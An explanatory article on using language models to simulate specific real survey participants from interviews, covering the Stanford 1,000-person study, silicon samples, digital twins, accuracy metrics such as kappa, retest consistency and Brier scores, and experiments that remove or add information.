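# Simulating specific real people with language models built from interviews

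## Simulating a particular person with a language model

An individual simulation is a large language model that researchers have prompted or trained to answer questions as one particular real person would. A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The researchers first gather material about the person, such as the transcript of a long interview or answers to hundreds of survey questions. They then ask the model new questions and compare its answers with the person's own. Since late 2024, they have done this with groups of a thousand or more people. Most of these researchers are social scientists who hope to test survey questions or public health messages on simulated people before paying real participants.

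### One simulated person, step by step

Take an invented participant, Marian, who is 61 and drove a school bus in a small Ohio town for 22 years. At one point in her interview she talks about the job:

> They cut the late bus run, so the kids who stayed for band had no way home. I drove a few of them in my own car until the principal found out. I don't love paying taxes, but you can tell how much a town cares about its children from the condition of the school roof.

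The interviewer never asks Marian about national spending, but the researchers want to know how she would answer a survey question about whether the country spends too much, too little, or about the right amount on education.

Researchers send the model a prompt, which is the text it is to continue. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known design. In the paper's November 2026 revision, the prompt opens with a standing instruction ("You are simulating a specific real survey respondent") and a request to answer "exactly as this person would", using only what the model can infer from the material. Marian's whole transcript follows between labels, then up to four survey questions with their permitted answers, and a form with one blank per question. The model has to fill each blank with one of the permitted answers, word for word.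 On the education question, it fills in "too little" for Marian.

The model is the same for every participant. Given another participant's transcript and the same question, it answers as that participant. This works because a language model is essentially a conditional probability distribution, p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), which gives the probability of each possible next word, or piece of a word, given all the text before it. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), "home" is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come", but less likely after "Can you eat". Marian's transcript changes the probabilities in the same way, with far more text. The model would still answer the question without it, so her story matters only as far as it changes that default answer.

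Marian also fills in the survey herself, and her answers to the questions being tested are kept out of the prompt. Suppose she ticked "about right" because she thinks the schools have enough money but waste it on administrators. Then the simulation's answer of "too little" is wrong, however well it seems to fit the way she came across in the interview.

The same survey asks whether sex before marriage is always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes, or not wrong at all. Marian's comments about bus routes and school roofs give the model very little evidence of her view. It still has to answer, and it may rely on whatever its training text implies about 61-year-old women in small Ohio towns.

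### Types, characters and participants

That fallback simulates a demographic type, though people often confuse this with simulating Marian herself. A demographic simulation starts from a few facts, such as age, gender, race and politics. It represents everyone who shares those facts and cannot distinguish Marian from the others. A researcher can judge it by checking whether many such answers, taken together, have the same distribution as the group's answers.

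Simulating a character is different from simulating a living person. When a model plays Hermione Granger or Socrates, a reader can judge whether the performance fits the books or is engaging, but there are no questionnaire answers from the character to compare it with. A living participant can fill out a questionnaire, so researchers can check the simulation's answers against the person's own.

*From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of role-playing systems, similarly distinguishes demographic, character and individualized personas. It counts real celebrities and historical figures as characters, since a model has usually been trained on plenty of text about them. It defines an individualized persona as one built from a specific person's own data and updated as more data arrive. Marian's simulation fits this last category, except that researchers normally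 collect the material only once, so it represents her as she was in the weeks of the study.

### From an invented town to real participants

The simulation of specific people grew out of two earlier lines of work, one that used information from real people to study groups and another that built detailed fictional individuals.

Argyle and colleagues began the first line of research with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They turned the records of real American survey respondents into short first-person backstories ("Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative") and had GPT-3 continue the text. In one study, the model had to list four words describing Democrats or Republicans. In another, the backstory included up to ten facts, such as church attendance and state of residence, and the model had to complete a sentence beginning "In 2016, I voted for". In a third, the prompt was written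 as an interview with a respondent's answers to eleven questions, and GPT-3 supplied the twelfth answer.

Argyle and colleagues call the result a silicon sample. It deals with an awkward fact about training text, which is that people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of voters. Write B for a backstory and V for a vote. Left alone, GPT-3 in effect averages over its own lopsided mix of backstories. The researchers instead took their backstories from a nationally representative survey and averaged over those:

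P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B), summed over the backstories B in the survey.

The survey now supplies P(B), so the model only has to get P(V | B) right, the chance of a vote given a backstory.

A simulated sample can pass this test and still be wrong about many individuals. Suppose 60 of every 100 people with a given backstory vote Republican. A simulation that picks "Republican" at random 60% of the time will, on average, get the total right but match the actual voter in only 52 cases out of 100 (0.6² + 0.4²). Argyle and colleagues wrote that their approach does not imply that a model "can simulate a specific individual". In their voting study, they compared each simulated voter with the real one but interpreted the agreement as evidence about groups. In the interview-format study, they did not check individuals.

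The method became popular, and by 2025 the paper, published in a journal in 2023, had more than 1,300 citations, according to *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025), which repeats the interview-format study under varied settings. Researchers still use silicon samples with current models. For example, *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares two ways of drawing them from GPT 5.4.

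The second line of work began with *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which placed 25 characters in a small video-game village and described each in one paragraph. John Lin, for example, keeps the pharmacy, loves his family, and thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is a kind man. The software used these descriptions to have the characters plan their days, hold conversations and pass on news. One character initially intended to throw a Valentine's Day party, and the invitations spread from there.

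Most of the engineering in the town went into memory. The model could accept only a limited amount of text, and a character's experiences soon exceeded that limit. The software therefore logged every event and scored it for recency, importance and relevance to the present moment. It added the three scores with equal weight and put only the top-ranked memories into the prompt. From time to time the model also drew general conclusions from the log, such as that a character cares about his research, and stored them as further memories. Park and colleagues judged the characters by whether their behaviour was believable, not whether it was accurate, because characters such as John Lin were fictional and had no real counterparts to compare them with.

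In November 2024 a team with several of the same members combined the two lines of research. They had recruited 1,052 American adults for two-hour interviews, and scored each simulation against the person it represented. They no longer used a system for selecting memories, since a whole transcript now fitted into the prompt. The 2024 version used OpenAI's GPT-4o and added notes that the model had written from the viewpoint of various social sciences. The 2026 revision uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and omits the notes.

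The 2024 paper kept the name "generative agent", so the term can mean either a fictional character or a simulation of a real respondent. A group at Columbia University, which works from more than 500 survey answers per person, prefers "digital twin".

### Prompting and fine-tuning

All the methods described so far rely on prompting, which puts the person's data in the model's input and leaves the model itself unchanged. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024), another survey of the field, describes this as the predominant approach to role-play. Its appeal is that a new participant needs only a new prompt. However, Chen and colleagues note that long prompts use more computation and that a model's input limit restricts how much it can take in.

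Fine-tuning trains a model further by adjusting its numerical weights. One could fine-tune a separate model on each person's writings or conversations, but each new person would require another round of training. In their 2026 revision, Park and colleagues instead train a single model on many participants at once, using Qwen3.5-27B, whose weights anyone can download. Each training example consists of one participant's interview and survey answers with some answers removed, and the model learns to supply the missing ones. The researchers test it on participants whose data was not used in training. The model still receives the new person's record in its prompt, and it applies what it learned from the training participants about how such records tend to relate to answers.

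In practice, the choice is between only prompting a model and first training it on other people's answers. Training requires a few hundred other people to have already answered the question, or at least very similar ones, and no such answers exist for a judgment that nobody has yet made. Park and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning can make a model worse at tasks outside its training set.

### What goes into the record

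The simplest input is a demographic descriptor. For Marian, it would be five short statements giving her ideology, party, race, gender and age. A paragraph in the participant's own words provides somewhat more detail. Park and colleagues call a simulation built from such a paragraph a persona simulation. They asked people to describe themselves as they might to a stranger, and one participant wrote about being 20, living in New York City, and loving sports, travel and family.

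In a survey simulation, the model's input is the person's answers to other survey questions. The researchers remove the question they want predicted, but closely related ones may remain. When the model predicts Marian's view of sex before marriage, its input may include her view of sex between people in their early teens. Anyone comparing this input with a transcript about buses has to allow for that advantage.

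An interview simulation gets the interview transcript. The questions in Park and colleagues' script come from the American Voices Project, a study in which sociologists interviewed a cross-section of Americans. Participants tell their life story and describe a crossroads in it. They also talk about their neighbourhood, their health, any dealings with the police, and how they would find $400 in an emergency. An interview takes two hours, but it lets people bring up what they find important, which a multiple-choice form cannot do. A combined simulation gets both the transcript and the survey answers.

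### What the simulations have to predict

Three instruments recur in this research, and they ask for rather different things.

The General Social Survey (GSS) is a long-running American survey of people's circumstances and opinions, on subjects such as government spending, race relations and belief in God. Most of its questions offer a fixed set of answers, so researchers can check whether a simulation picks the same answer as the person.

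The Big Five are the personality traits that psychologists most often measure: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In the version these studies usually use, people rate how well 44 statements describe them, and averaging the ratings for each trait gives a score from 1 to 5.

In economic games, participants make choices with real money. In the dictator game, for instance, a participant receives $5 and decides how much to give to another participant, who has no say. The other games involve trusting a stranger, contributing to a common pot, and choosing whether to cooperate with a partner. Unlike the GSS and the Big Five, which record what people say about the world and themselves, the games record how people act when generosity costs them money.

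### Acting for someone

Simulating survey respondents is relevant to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, because an agent that acts for people needs some ability to estimate how they would respond. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), a policy brief on the interview study, separates two kinds of AI agent: those that book flights and make payments for people, and those that estimate how people would respond to something. But Chen and colleagues list acting as a person's proxy among the common uses of individualized personas.

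Suppose Marian has an assistant that handles her money and her mail. In the same week, a nephew asks for a loan and the school's booster club asks for a donation. Her instructions cover neither case, and the assistant can't interrupt her over every letter. It has to guess what she would decide, and if it guesses badly, it spends her money on something she would have refused. Simulating a specific person involves the same kind of guess, but under conditions where someone can check it.

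These simulations are also a first, modest step towards value extrapolation, the attempt to work out what a person would want in cases they have not considered, or after learning and reflecting more. The interview script asks participants what they value most in life only in its last question, and the interviewer allows 80 seconds for it. A simulation therefore has to guess at someone's values mostly from what they said about their family, work and bills.

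## How a simulation's accuracy is measured

If Marian and her simulation both answer ten survey questions and seven of the answers match, the simulation is 70% accurate. Whether that is good depends on how many of her answers a stranger could have guessed and how many Marian would repeat if she took the survey again.

### Matches and distances

The simplest score is exact-match accuracy:

accuracy = number of matching answers ÷ number of questions.

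For the General Social Survey (GSS), Park and colleagues calculate the percentage of questions on which the simulation gives the participant's exact answer. They then average these percentages across participants, so the result describes a typical person rather than a typical question. If a participant says sex before marriage is "always wrong", a simulation that answers "almost always wrong" scores no better than one that answers "not wrong at all".

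When the answers are numbers, researchers usually measure how far the simulated answers are from the actual ones instead. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of these gaps, ignoring their sign, so lower is better. Park and colleagues rescale each economic game so that the lowest possible choice is 0 and the highest is 1. If Marian gives away $2 of her $5 in the dictator game and her simulation gives $1, the choices become 0.4 and 0.2, and the error is 0.2. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can only cooperate (1) or refuse (0), so a wrong guess gives an error of 1. If Marian's simulation guesses wrong there, its MAE over the two games is (0.2 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.6.

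The Columbia group turns the same distance into a score where higher is better. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, compute

accuracy = 1 − MAD ÷ range,

where MAD, the mean absolute deviation, is again the average gap, and the range is the length of the scale. If Marian answers 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 and her simulation answers 2, the score is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. On a yes-or-no question this formula agrees with exact matching, but on longer scales it is far more lenient. A simulation that always answers 3 on a five-point scale is never more than 2 points off, so it cannot score below 0.5, even for someone who never answers 3. An accuracy of 75% means little until one knows which formula produced it.

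### What guesswork would score

The score that random answers get shows how lenient a formula is. Random answers score an average of 0.629 on the Columbia formula across the questions in that study. They score 35% on the 150 GSS questions that Park and colleagues score by exact match.

The modal baseline predicts the most common answer to each question for every participant. If 85 out of 100 participants have never served in the military, predicting "never served" for everyone is right 85% of the time and requires no knowledge of any individual. On the GSS questions, this baseline is 59.3% accurate, so a score of 60% is almost no evidence that a simulation can tell people apart. For numerical answers, the equivalent is to predict the sample's average for everyone.

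The modal baseline has a small advantage because it uses the sample's own most common answers, which nobody has before running the study. Park and colleagues checked this by using the most common answers from the public 2022 GSS instead. On the 132 questions they could compare, the GSS answers were right 56.3% of the time and the sample's own 57.2%. When nobody has asked a question before, there is no common answer to look up, so the natural comparison is the model default, the answer a model gives when told nothing about the person.

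Cohen's κ builds the correction for guesswork into the score itself:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated sets of answers would match if each kept its overall mix of answers. On 35 GSS questions about facts and behaviour, Park and colleagues' demographic simulations matched participants' answers 65% of the time, but their average κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.08.

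### Comparing with the person's own second answers

At the other end of the scale is the person. Park and colleagues had their participants retake the surveys about two weeks later, and on the GSS questions people repeated 79.5% of their own answers. Normalized accuracy divides by this retest consistency:

normalized accuracy = simulation's accuracy ÷ person's retest consistency.

If Marian repeats 80% of her answers and her simulation matches 70%, its normalized accuracy is 0.875.

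Dividing raw accuracy by the retest figure makes weak predictors look good. The modal baseline, which predicts the same answers for everyone, has a normalized accuracy of 59.3 ÷ 79.5, or about 0.75. The November 2026 revision of the Stanford paper keeps normalized accuracy in its appendix. Its main text gives raw accuracy next to the retest figure, which is easier to interpret.

A more informative number is the share of the gap between baseline and retest that the simulation closes:

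share closed = (simulation − baseline) ÷ (retest − baseline).

With a baseline of 60%, a retest of 80% and a simulation at 70%, the simulation closes 10 ÷ 20, or half, of the gap between baseline and retest. The same formula works for errors, where both differences are negative. The result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Park and colleagues' most accurate prompted simulations, at 72.8%, close 67% of the gap measured from the modal baseline and 85% measured from random guessing. Their normalized accuracy is 0.92.

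### Retest consistency is not a ceiling

It is tempting to treat retest consistency as the best score any simulation could reach, but a simulation can beat it. Suppose Marian has no fixed answer to some question. Each time she meets it, she picks option k with probability pₖ, regardless of what she picked before. The probability that two of her answers agree is

P(agree) = Σ pₖ².

A simulation that knows these probabilities does best by always naming the likeliest option, and it is right with probability max pₖ. That is never worse, because

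Σ pₖ² ≤ max pₖ · Σ pₖ = max pₖ.

If Marian says "too little" 80% of the time and "about right" 20% of the time, two of her answers will match in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. The simulation that always says "too little" matches her 80% of the time, so its normalized accuracy is 0.80 / 0.68 = 1.18. A simulation that randomly gave each answer as often as she does would match her only 68% of the time. The same arithmetic applied to the voters earlier, where the simulation got the total right but matched only 52 voters in 100.

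How far the true accuracy ceiling lies above the retest rate depends on how inconsistency is spread across people. Suppose 80% of people repeat their answer to a yes-or-no question. If 60% always give the same answer and the other 40% answer at random each time, the best possible guesses are right for all of the first group and half of the second, so the ceiling is also 80%. If everyone is equally inconsistent, each person gives their usual answer with a probability of about 0.89, so the ceiling is about 89%. The retest rate alone isn't enough to tell which case applies.

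This happens with real data too. In the first round of the Stanford study, which used GPT-4o, one survey question asked whether the participant's mother had worked for pay for at least a year while they were growing up. The interviewer had asked nearly the same thing. The simulations got it right 97% of the time, while participants agreed with themselves only about 92% of the time. (Park and colleagues later stopped scoring questions that overlapped with the interview in this way.)

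Memory has the opposite effect. Suppose that on the second occasion Marian remembers her earlier answer with probability m and simply repeats it. Her consistency becomes

m + (1 − m) · Σ pₖ².

If a participant remembers and repeats her first answer half the time, her retest agreement rises from 68% to 84%. Her underlying view is no more settled, and the best guess about her first answer is still right only 80% of the time. No simulation could therefore reach the retest figure without having seen that answer.

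Taking a survey may also change how people answer the next time. *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey* (Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche, 2017) reports convincing evidence of this for at least some questions, based on the 2006, 2008 and 2010 surveys.

### Correlation within a person and across people

Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Researchers can apply it to a simulation in two ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the simulation's accuracy.

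Within-person correlation compares one person's answers with the simulated ones across many questions. Across-person correlation compares actual and simulated answers to one question across the sample. In the invented example below, Marian and three neighbours rate their support for three things from 0 to 10. Each cell gives the person's answer, then the simulation's.

| | Clean drinking water | Higher pay for bus drivers | A town golf course | Within-person correlation |
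|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marian | 10 / 10 | 7 / 5 | 3 / 3 | 0.95 |
| Luis | 10 / 8 | 5 / 5 | 1 / 3 | 1.00 |
| Dana | 8 / 10 | 7 / 7 | 1 / 1 | 0.98 |
| Owen | 8 / 8 | 5 / 7 | 3 / 1 | 0.87 |
| Across-person correlation | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

The within-person correlations are very high, but only because the simulations reflect that everybody likes clean water more than golf courses. On each question, people with high simulated answers are no more likely than others to have given high answers themselves. Using these simulations to find the golf course's supporters would work no better than picking names at random.

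Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, simulated participants from the Columbia dataset on 17 tasks, mostly classic experiments on biases in judgment. Within-person correlations were medium to large, but most across-person correlations were below 0.30. On about half the tasks, the across-person correlations were no higher than random answers could produce. The two best-known research groups appear to disagree largely because they report different measures. Park and colleagues mainly report within-person correlations, while Peng and colleagues report across-person correlations, which averaged about 0.20.

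Peng and colleagues argue that social scientists more often need the across-person measure, because they ask who is more likely to vote for a candidate or buy a product. The within-person measure might be of some use for an assistant acting for Marian, which has to predict which of several things she would rank highest. However, a high value is evidence that the simulation captures something specific to her only if it exceeds what a demographic simulation achieves. Demographic simulations can already score high, as Park and colleagues' did on the Big Five, where they reached 0.73.

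Across-person correlation is also incomplete, because it ignores the level of the answers. Suppose two people rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. If their simulations both answer 3, each is one point off. If the simulations answer 3 and 5, each is still one point off, but the two people are in the right order. On a real question of this kind, Peng and colleagues found that giving the model a person's full record instead of only demographics raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56, but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

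Both groups average correlations using Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)). They convert each r to z, average the z values and convert back, so 0.5 and 0.9 average to 0.77 rather than 0.70. The method is awkward for the economic games, where each person makes only five choices. Someone who repeats all five has a correlation of exactly 1 and an infinite z. Park and colleagues cap these correlations at 0.999999, but that still gives a z of 7.25, about five times the z for a correlation of 0.90. A few perfectly consistent people can therefore raise the average a lot, so MAE is the safer score for the games.

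### Correcting a correlation for noise

Random noise in either set of answers lowers a correlation. Spearman's correction, named after the psychologist Charles Spearman, estimates what the correlation would be without it:

corrected r = observed r ÷ √(reliability of the person's answers × reliability of the simulation's answers).

Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of answers that is not random noise. Researchers often estimate it by correlating answers from two occasions or, for a simulation, from two runs. A simulation that gives identical answers every time has a reliability of 1. If people's answers have a reliability of 0.64 and their observed correlation with that simulation's answers is 0.56, the correlation corrected for noise is 0.56 ÷ √(0.64 × 1) = 0.70.

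If people's answers have a reliability of 0.64, their answers from two rounds correlate at 0.64, but a simulation that captured their underlying views perfectly would correlate with either round at 0.80, the square root of 0.64. The retest correlation is therefore not an upper limit on a simulation's correlation, and normalized correlation, which divides by the retest correlation, can exceed 1.

The correction describes underlying tendencies, but someone who runs a simulation once gets the noisy answer, so for most practical purposes the uncorrected figure is the relevant one. The correction also raises a given raw result more when the simulation is less stable. If the simulation in the example had a reliability of only 0.81, the same observed 0.56 would become 0.78. Park and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 was about four percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o on the GSS, but the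 two were indistinguishable after Spearman's correction because GPT-4o's answers vary more between runs.

### Why people's answers change

Each of these adjustments depends on why Marian's second answer differs from her first. She may have changed her mind, misread the question, or never had a settled view.

Two rounds of answers cannot separate real change from noise, but three rounds can. Hout and Hastings (2016), in *Reliability of the Core Items in the General Social Survey*, used GSS panels from 2006 to 2014, in which the same people took the survey three times at two-year intervals. Real change builds up over time, so it weakens the correlation between the first and third rounds more than between neighbouring ones. Noise weakens all of them equally. In its simplest form, the estimate is

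reliability = (r₁₂ × r₂₃) ÷ r₁₃.

If neighbouring rounds correlate at 0.63 and the outer two at 0.567, reliability is 0.70.

Hout and Hastings found that 62 of 293 core questions had a reliability above 0.85 and another 71 had one between 0.70 and 0.85. Questions of fact, especially about demography and religion, were generally more reliable than questions of opinion. Questions about racial and gender discrimination and racial stereotypes made up most of the 15 below 0.40. The method sometimes counts real changes in people's lives as unreliability. Hours worked and unemployment scored as less reliable than most questions about work because the recession had changed people's circumstances.

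Other work on the same panels suggests that most attitudes do not drift far. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey used 183 attitudes and behaviours to test whether people keep updating their views or hold settled dispositions. The results were complex but fitted settled dispositions better. This roughly matches the model of repeated draws, in which answers vary around something fairly stable.

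Park and colleagues compared their two-week retest with Hout and Hastings's reliability estimates from the GSS panels for 131 shared questions. Questions that were unreliable in the panels also tended to be inconsistent over two weeks (r = 0.68), but the two-week correlations were higher on average (0.81 against 0.73) and for 108 of the individual questions. Park and colleagues infer that people's views changed little in two weeks and that participants partly remembered their answers, or that answering online made them more consistent. They conclude that the retest is, if anything, a demanding benchmark. That seems right about memory, but a good guesser can also predict a wavering person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them, which makes the benchmark easier to meet. Nobody has shown which effect is larger for the GSS.

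Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about what causes the noise in survey answers. Philip Converse thought that many people have no real opinions on public issues and answer more or less at random. Others blamed badly designed questions. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed that people hold conflicting considerations and answer from whichever is on their mind. Marian says school spending is about right on a day when she is thinking about wasteful administrators, and too low on a day when she has driven past the school's leaking roof.

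In the working paper *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) argue that neither missing opinions nor bad questions are the main cause of unstable survey answers. They asked people to choose between two invented candidates for Congress, showed them several other pairs, and then repeated the original question within the same survey. One example in their conference slides pairs a 52-year-old divorced Republican with a 60-year-old married Democrat and gives ten other details about each. Respondents' circumstances had no time to change, and they apparently did not notice the repetition. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% switched candidates, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random.

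Jenke and King then tried to eliminate the switching. They improved the wording of four questions from a national election survey, but this had no significant effect. They also asked the same question before both versions, so that people would have the same considerations in mind each time, and this had no significant effect either. In another experiment, they told respondents that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice, gave no other information, and had them vote for four offices. The sensible choice was A every time, but 45% of respondents mixed their votes. Jenke and King conclude that much of the instability is inherent in how people decide.

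The last experiment is not decisive, since some people may have split their votes deliberately as a hedge. It also used invented candidates, about whom nobody could have had a prior opinion, whereas people can already have opinions on subjects such as sex before marriage. Jenke and King's results also suggest that instability depends partly on the question. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, but 53% changed their answer to a long-winded question about where they stood on a seven-point scale of environmental regulation. Attention mattered too. People who spent two seconds choosing between candidates answered almost at random, while instability levelled off at about 22% among those who took ten seconds or more.

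Current simulations change their answers much less than people do. When Park and colleagues ran their interview simulations twice with Claude Opus 5.5, 96% of the GSS answers were the same both times, compared with 80% for the participants. This consistency helps with exact matching, which favors always giving the most likely answer, but it hides how uncertain each guess was.

One remedy is to have the simulation state a probability for each answer and to score those with the Brier score:

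Brier score = Σ (stated probability − outcome)², summed over the options,

where the outcome is 1 for the option the person chose and 0 for the rest. Lower is better. If Marian really does say "too little" 80% of the time, a simulation that states 80% and 20% will average 0.32, while one that claims to be certain of "too little" will average 0.40. Both would get the same exact-match accuracy. Park and colleagues convert this into a Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the simulation's Brier score divided by that of a simple forecast. Their simple forecast gives everyone the sample's own percentages, so a simulation scores above zero only if it adds something about the individual.

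## Experiments that remove, replace or add information

In the November 2026 revision of the Stanford paper, Park and colleagues' interview simulations reach 69.4% accuracy on the General Social Survey (GSS), compared with 60.4% for simulations given only demographics. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average, and which of those words produce the gain affects how useful an interview is for predicting other answers. If the model mostly looks up answers that people happened to give, an interview will be of little use for questions far from its topics, but it should help with a wider range of questions if the model infers something more general about the person.

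### Shortening the transcript

Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of the interview transcript, the equivalent of 96 minutes out of 120, and the simulations still reached 67.1%. The remaining fifth, about 1,300 words, kept roughly three quarters of the gain over demographics. On the Big Five, the correlation fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. A 24-minute interview might not do as well, because a random fifth of a long conversation still touches on family, work, health and politics, whereas the first 24 minutes might not get past the participant's life story.

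In a second test, a language model rewrote the transcripts as bullet points that kept the facts but dropped the speaker's wording. Marian's story about the late bus would become something like "drove students home in her own car without permission". With these summaries, the simulations scored 68.7% on the GSS, and the Big Five correlation was 0.82. So people's vocabulary, hesitations and turns of phrase seem to add less than one percentage point to the GSS score. Park and colleagues suggest that once the model has information relevant to a question, further detail rarely changes its prediction much.

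### Answers people had already given

Park and colleagues compared all 54,694 pairs of questions to find the GSS questions that overlapped with the interview. They dropped 27 from the scoring, including the one about the participant's star sign, which can be worked out from the birthday the interviewer asks for. With those questions included, the interview simulations would have scored 72.4%.

That screening can't catch answers that people volunteer. Someone asked about their health may reply that they are too disabled to work, which also answers a GSS question about employment. To find out how common this is, Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 read the transcripts of 200 participants. For each of the 150 scored questions, it classified the participant's answer as stated, implied or neither, and it had to cite a passage for the first two. On average, participants had stated the answers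 to 10.5% of the questions and stated or implied the answers to 41.4%.

| Type of GSS question | Stated | Stated or implied |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and behaviour | 32% | 70% |
| Self-descriptions | 16% | 72% |
| Political attitudes and votes | 2% | 26% |
| Social and moral attitudes | 1% | 24% |

In the interviews, no participant stated an answer to 67 of the 150 questions. Participants also rarely rated themselves the way the Big Five questionnaire asks, but they stated or implied an answer to 53% of its items, most often for neuroticism and least often for openness. In the economic games, the model found a basis for guessing a participant's choice in only 5.5% of cases.

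"Implied" covers inferences of very different strength. One participant said, "I've been on disability for about 17 years", so they almost certainly have no supervisor at work. Another said, "I usually vote in every election", so they probably voted in 2016. A third had once taken a class with free summer tuition and said such a class is now "out of my range". The model inferred their view on education spending from this. That inference is plausible, but Marian's case shows how such a guess can fail. The weakest inferences go from a general outlook to a specific policy. For example, the evidence for one participant's view on the death penalty was that they were "very liberal or progressive, almost in all situations". A demographic simulation can make the same inference, since its five facts include ideology and party.

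In an earlier analysis of 59 participants, Park and colleagues tested whether the interview simulations were more accurate than the demographic ones only because participants had directly answered some GSS questions in their interviews. They paired every interview answer with every GSS question, about 1.27 million pairs, and used a smaller model to label them. According to these labels, the interview answer gave no basis for answering the survey question in 96% of the pairs. They then removed GSS questions, starting with those that participants had most often answered directly. The interview simulations became less accurate as questions were removed, while the demographic simulations, which had no transcript, did not. However, the interview simulations stayed more accurate throughout, with a normalized accuracy of 0.79 against 0.71 after 80 questions were removed.

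After Park and colleagues dropped the 30 questions that participants had most often answered directly, the interview simulations led by 0.095. The lead was similar, at 0.080, after they dropped another 30 whose answers were easiest to infer.

The later analysis with Claude Opus 5.5 produced a consistent result. On questions whose answers people had neither stated nor clearly implied, the interview simulations were still five points more accurate than the demographic ones. Those questions make up nearly 59% of the total, so they account for roughly a third of the nine-point gain. Park and colleagues conclude that there is a further mechanism still to be identified. A simpler possible explanation is that the labels miss weak evidence. The model marked an answer as implied only if it could infer it with reasonable confidence, but several weak hints about someone's churchgoing, friends and money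 worries could together shift a prediction even if no single hint met that standard.

Coverage alone also doesn't determine accuracy. Park and colleagues applied the same procedure to people's survey answers and found that these stated or implied 54.8% of their other answers, compared with 41.4% for the interviews. Yet survey simulations, at 69.3%, were no more accurate than interview simulations. Interviews did better on background, work, religion, class and well-being, while surveys did better on attitudes. Combining the two improved accuracy in every section of the GSS, by one to six points.

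### Training on other people's answers

A simulation can also fail because the model incorrectly relates a person's record to the answer. For example, if a participant mentions attending church weekly, the model may overestimate how strongly that predicts their views on school prayer. Data from other participants can correct this.

Park and colleagues tested such training in two ways. First, they trained gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard statistical method that adds up the outputs of many small yes-or-no flowcharts, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it. The inputs were a person's demographics and other survey answers as coded data, with no text. Second, they fine-tuned the language model Qwen3.5-27B. Both times, they trained on four fifths of the participants and tested on the remaining fifth, rotating until everyone had been in the test group once.

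| Predictor | Information about the person | Trained on others' answers to the same questions | GSS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Survey | No | 69.3% |
| Decision trees | Survey and demographics | Yes | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Interview and survey | No | 72.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Interview and survey | No | 69.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Interview and survey | Yes | 75.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Demographics | Yes | 62.2% |

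The three Qwen rows use the same model and show the effects of training and information separately. Training adds 6.2 points when the information stays the same, and replacing demographics with the interview and survey adds 13.0 points when the kind of training stays the same. The model given only demographics was trained on hundreds of other people's answers to each question, but it beats the modal baseline by only about three points, so training didn't make up for the missing information about the person.

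The decision trees predict answers about three points more accurately than the survey simulations, using nearly the same data. They can't interpret text, but they do better because they have learned from other people's answers how responses to different survey questions are related. The prompted language model matches their accuracy only when it also has the interview, but it doesn't need other people's answers.

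Training helped less on the other two instruments. On the Big Five, the fine-tuned Qwen model given the interview and survey reached a correlation of 0.84, slightly below the 0.86 of the prompted Claude simulations. On the economic games, its error was 0.24 with the full record and 0.25 with demographics alone, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice. But the trained models gave nearly everyone the same answer, so the lower error need not reflect any knowledge of individuals. Guessing the median for everyone can also beat guessing the mean, because the median minimizes the average absolute error.

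### Traits and decisions

Attitudes measured by the GSS tend to be correlated. Someone's views on abortion, school prayer and sex before marriage are related to their religion and politics, so a model that learns about either can improve many of its predictions. Decisions in everyday dilemmas may have no such shared predictors.

Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, tested this kind of decision. Their participants were 46 adults, mostly in their twenties, about half living in North America and half in China. A language model asked each of them ten open questions about subjects such as fears, coping with stress and conflicts between values, then three to five more based on their answers. Participants typed their replies, which took about an hour. They then answered 25 questions about situations with no correct response, such as what to do about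 a friend who repeatedly cancels plans.

GPT-5 then predicted those answers from different parts of the interview. Su and colleagues compared its predictions with two baselines that used no interview: the model's default answer and the most common answer among the other participants.

| What GPT-5 received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| The ten main questions and answers | 39.5% |
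| The full interview | 40.0% |
| A summary of the interview | 38.8% |
| *No model: the most common answer* | 40.7% |

None of the differences is statistically reliable, and the confidence intervals rule out a benefit of more than about three or four points. A second model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, did no better, scoring 35.7% with the full interview and 37.2% with no information.

The researchers then examined why the predictions went wrong. The transcript might lack the relevant evidence, or the model might overlook it, fail to connect several passages, or draw the wrong conclusion from the right passage. Claude Opus 5.5 sorted all 453 wrong predictions on the multiple-choice questions into these groups. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's choice over the alternatives. Only 7% were errors of reasoning from relevant evidence. A second auditing model put the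 share with no useful evidence at about 90%.

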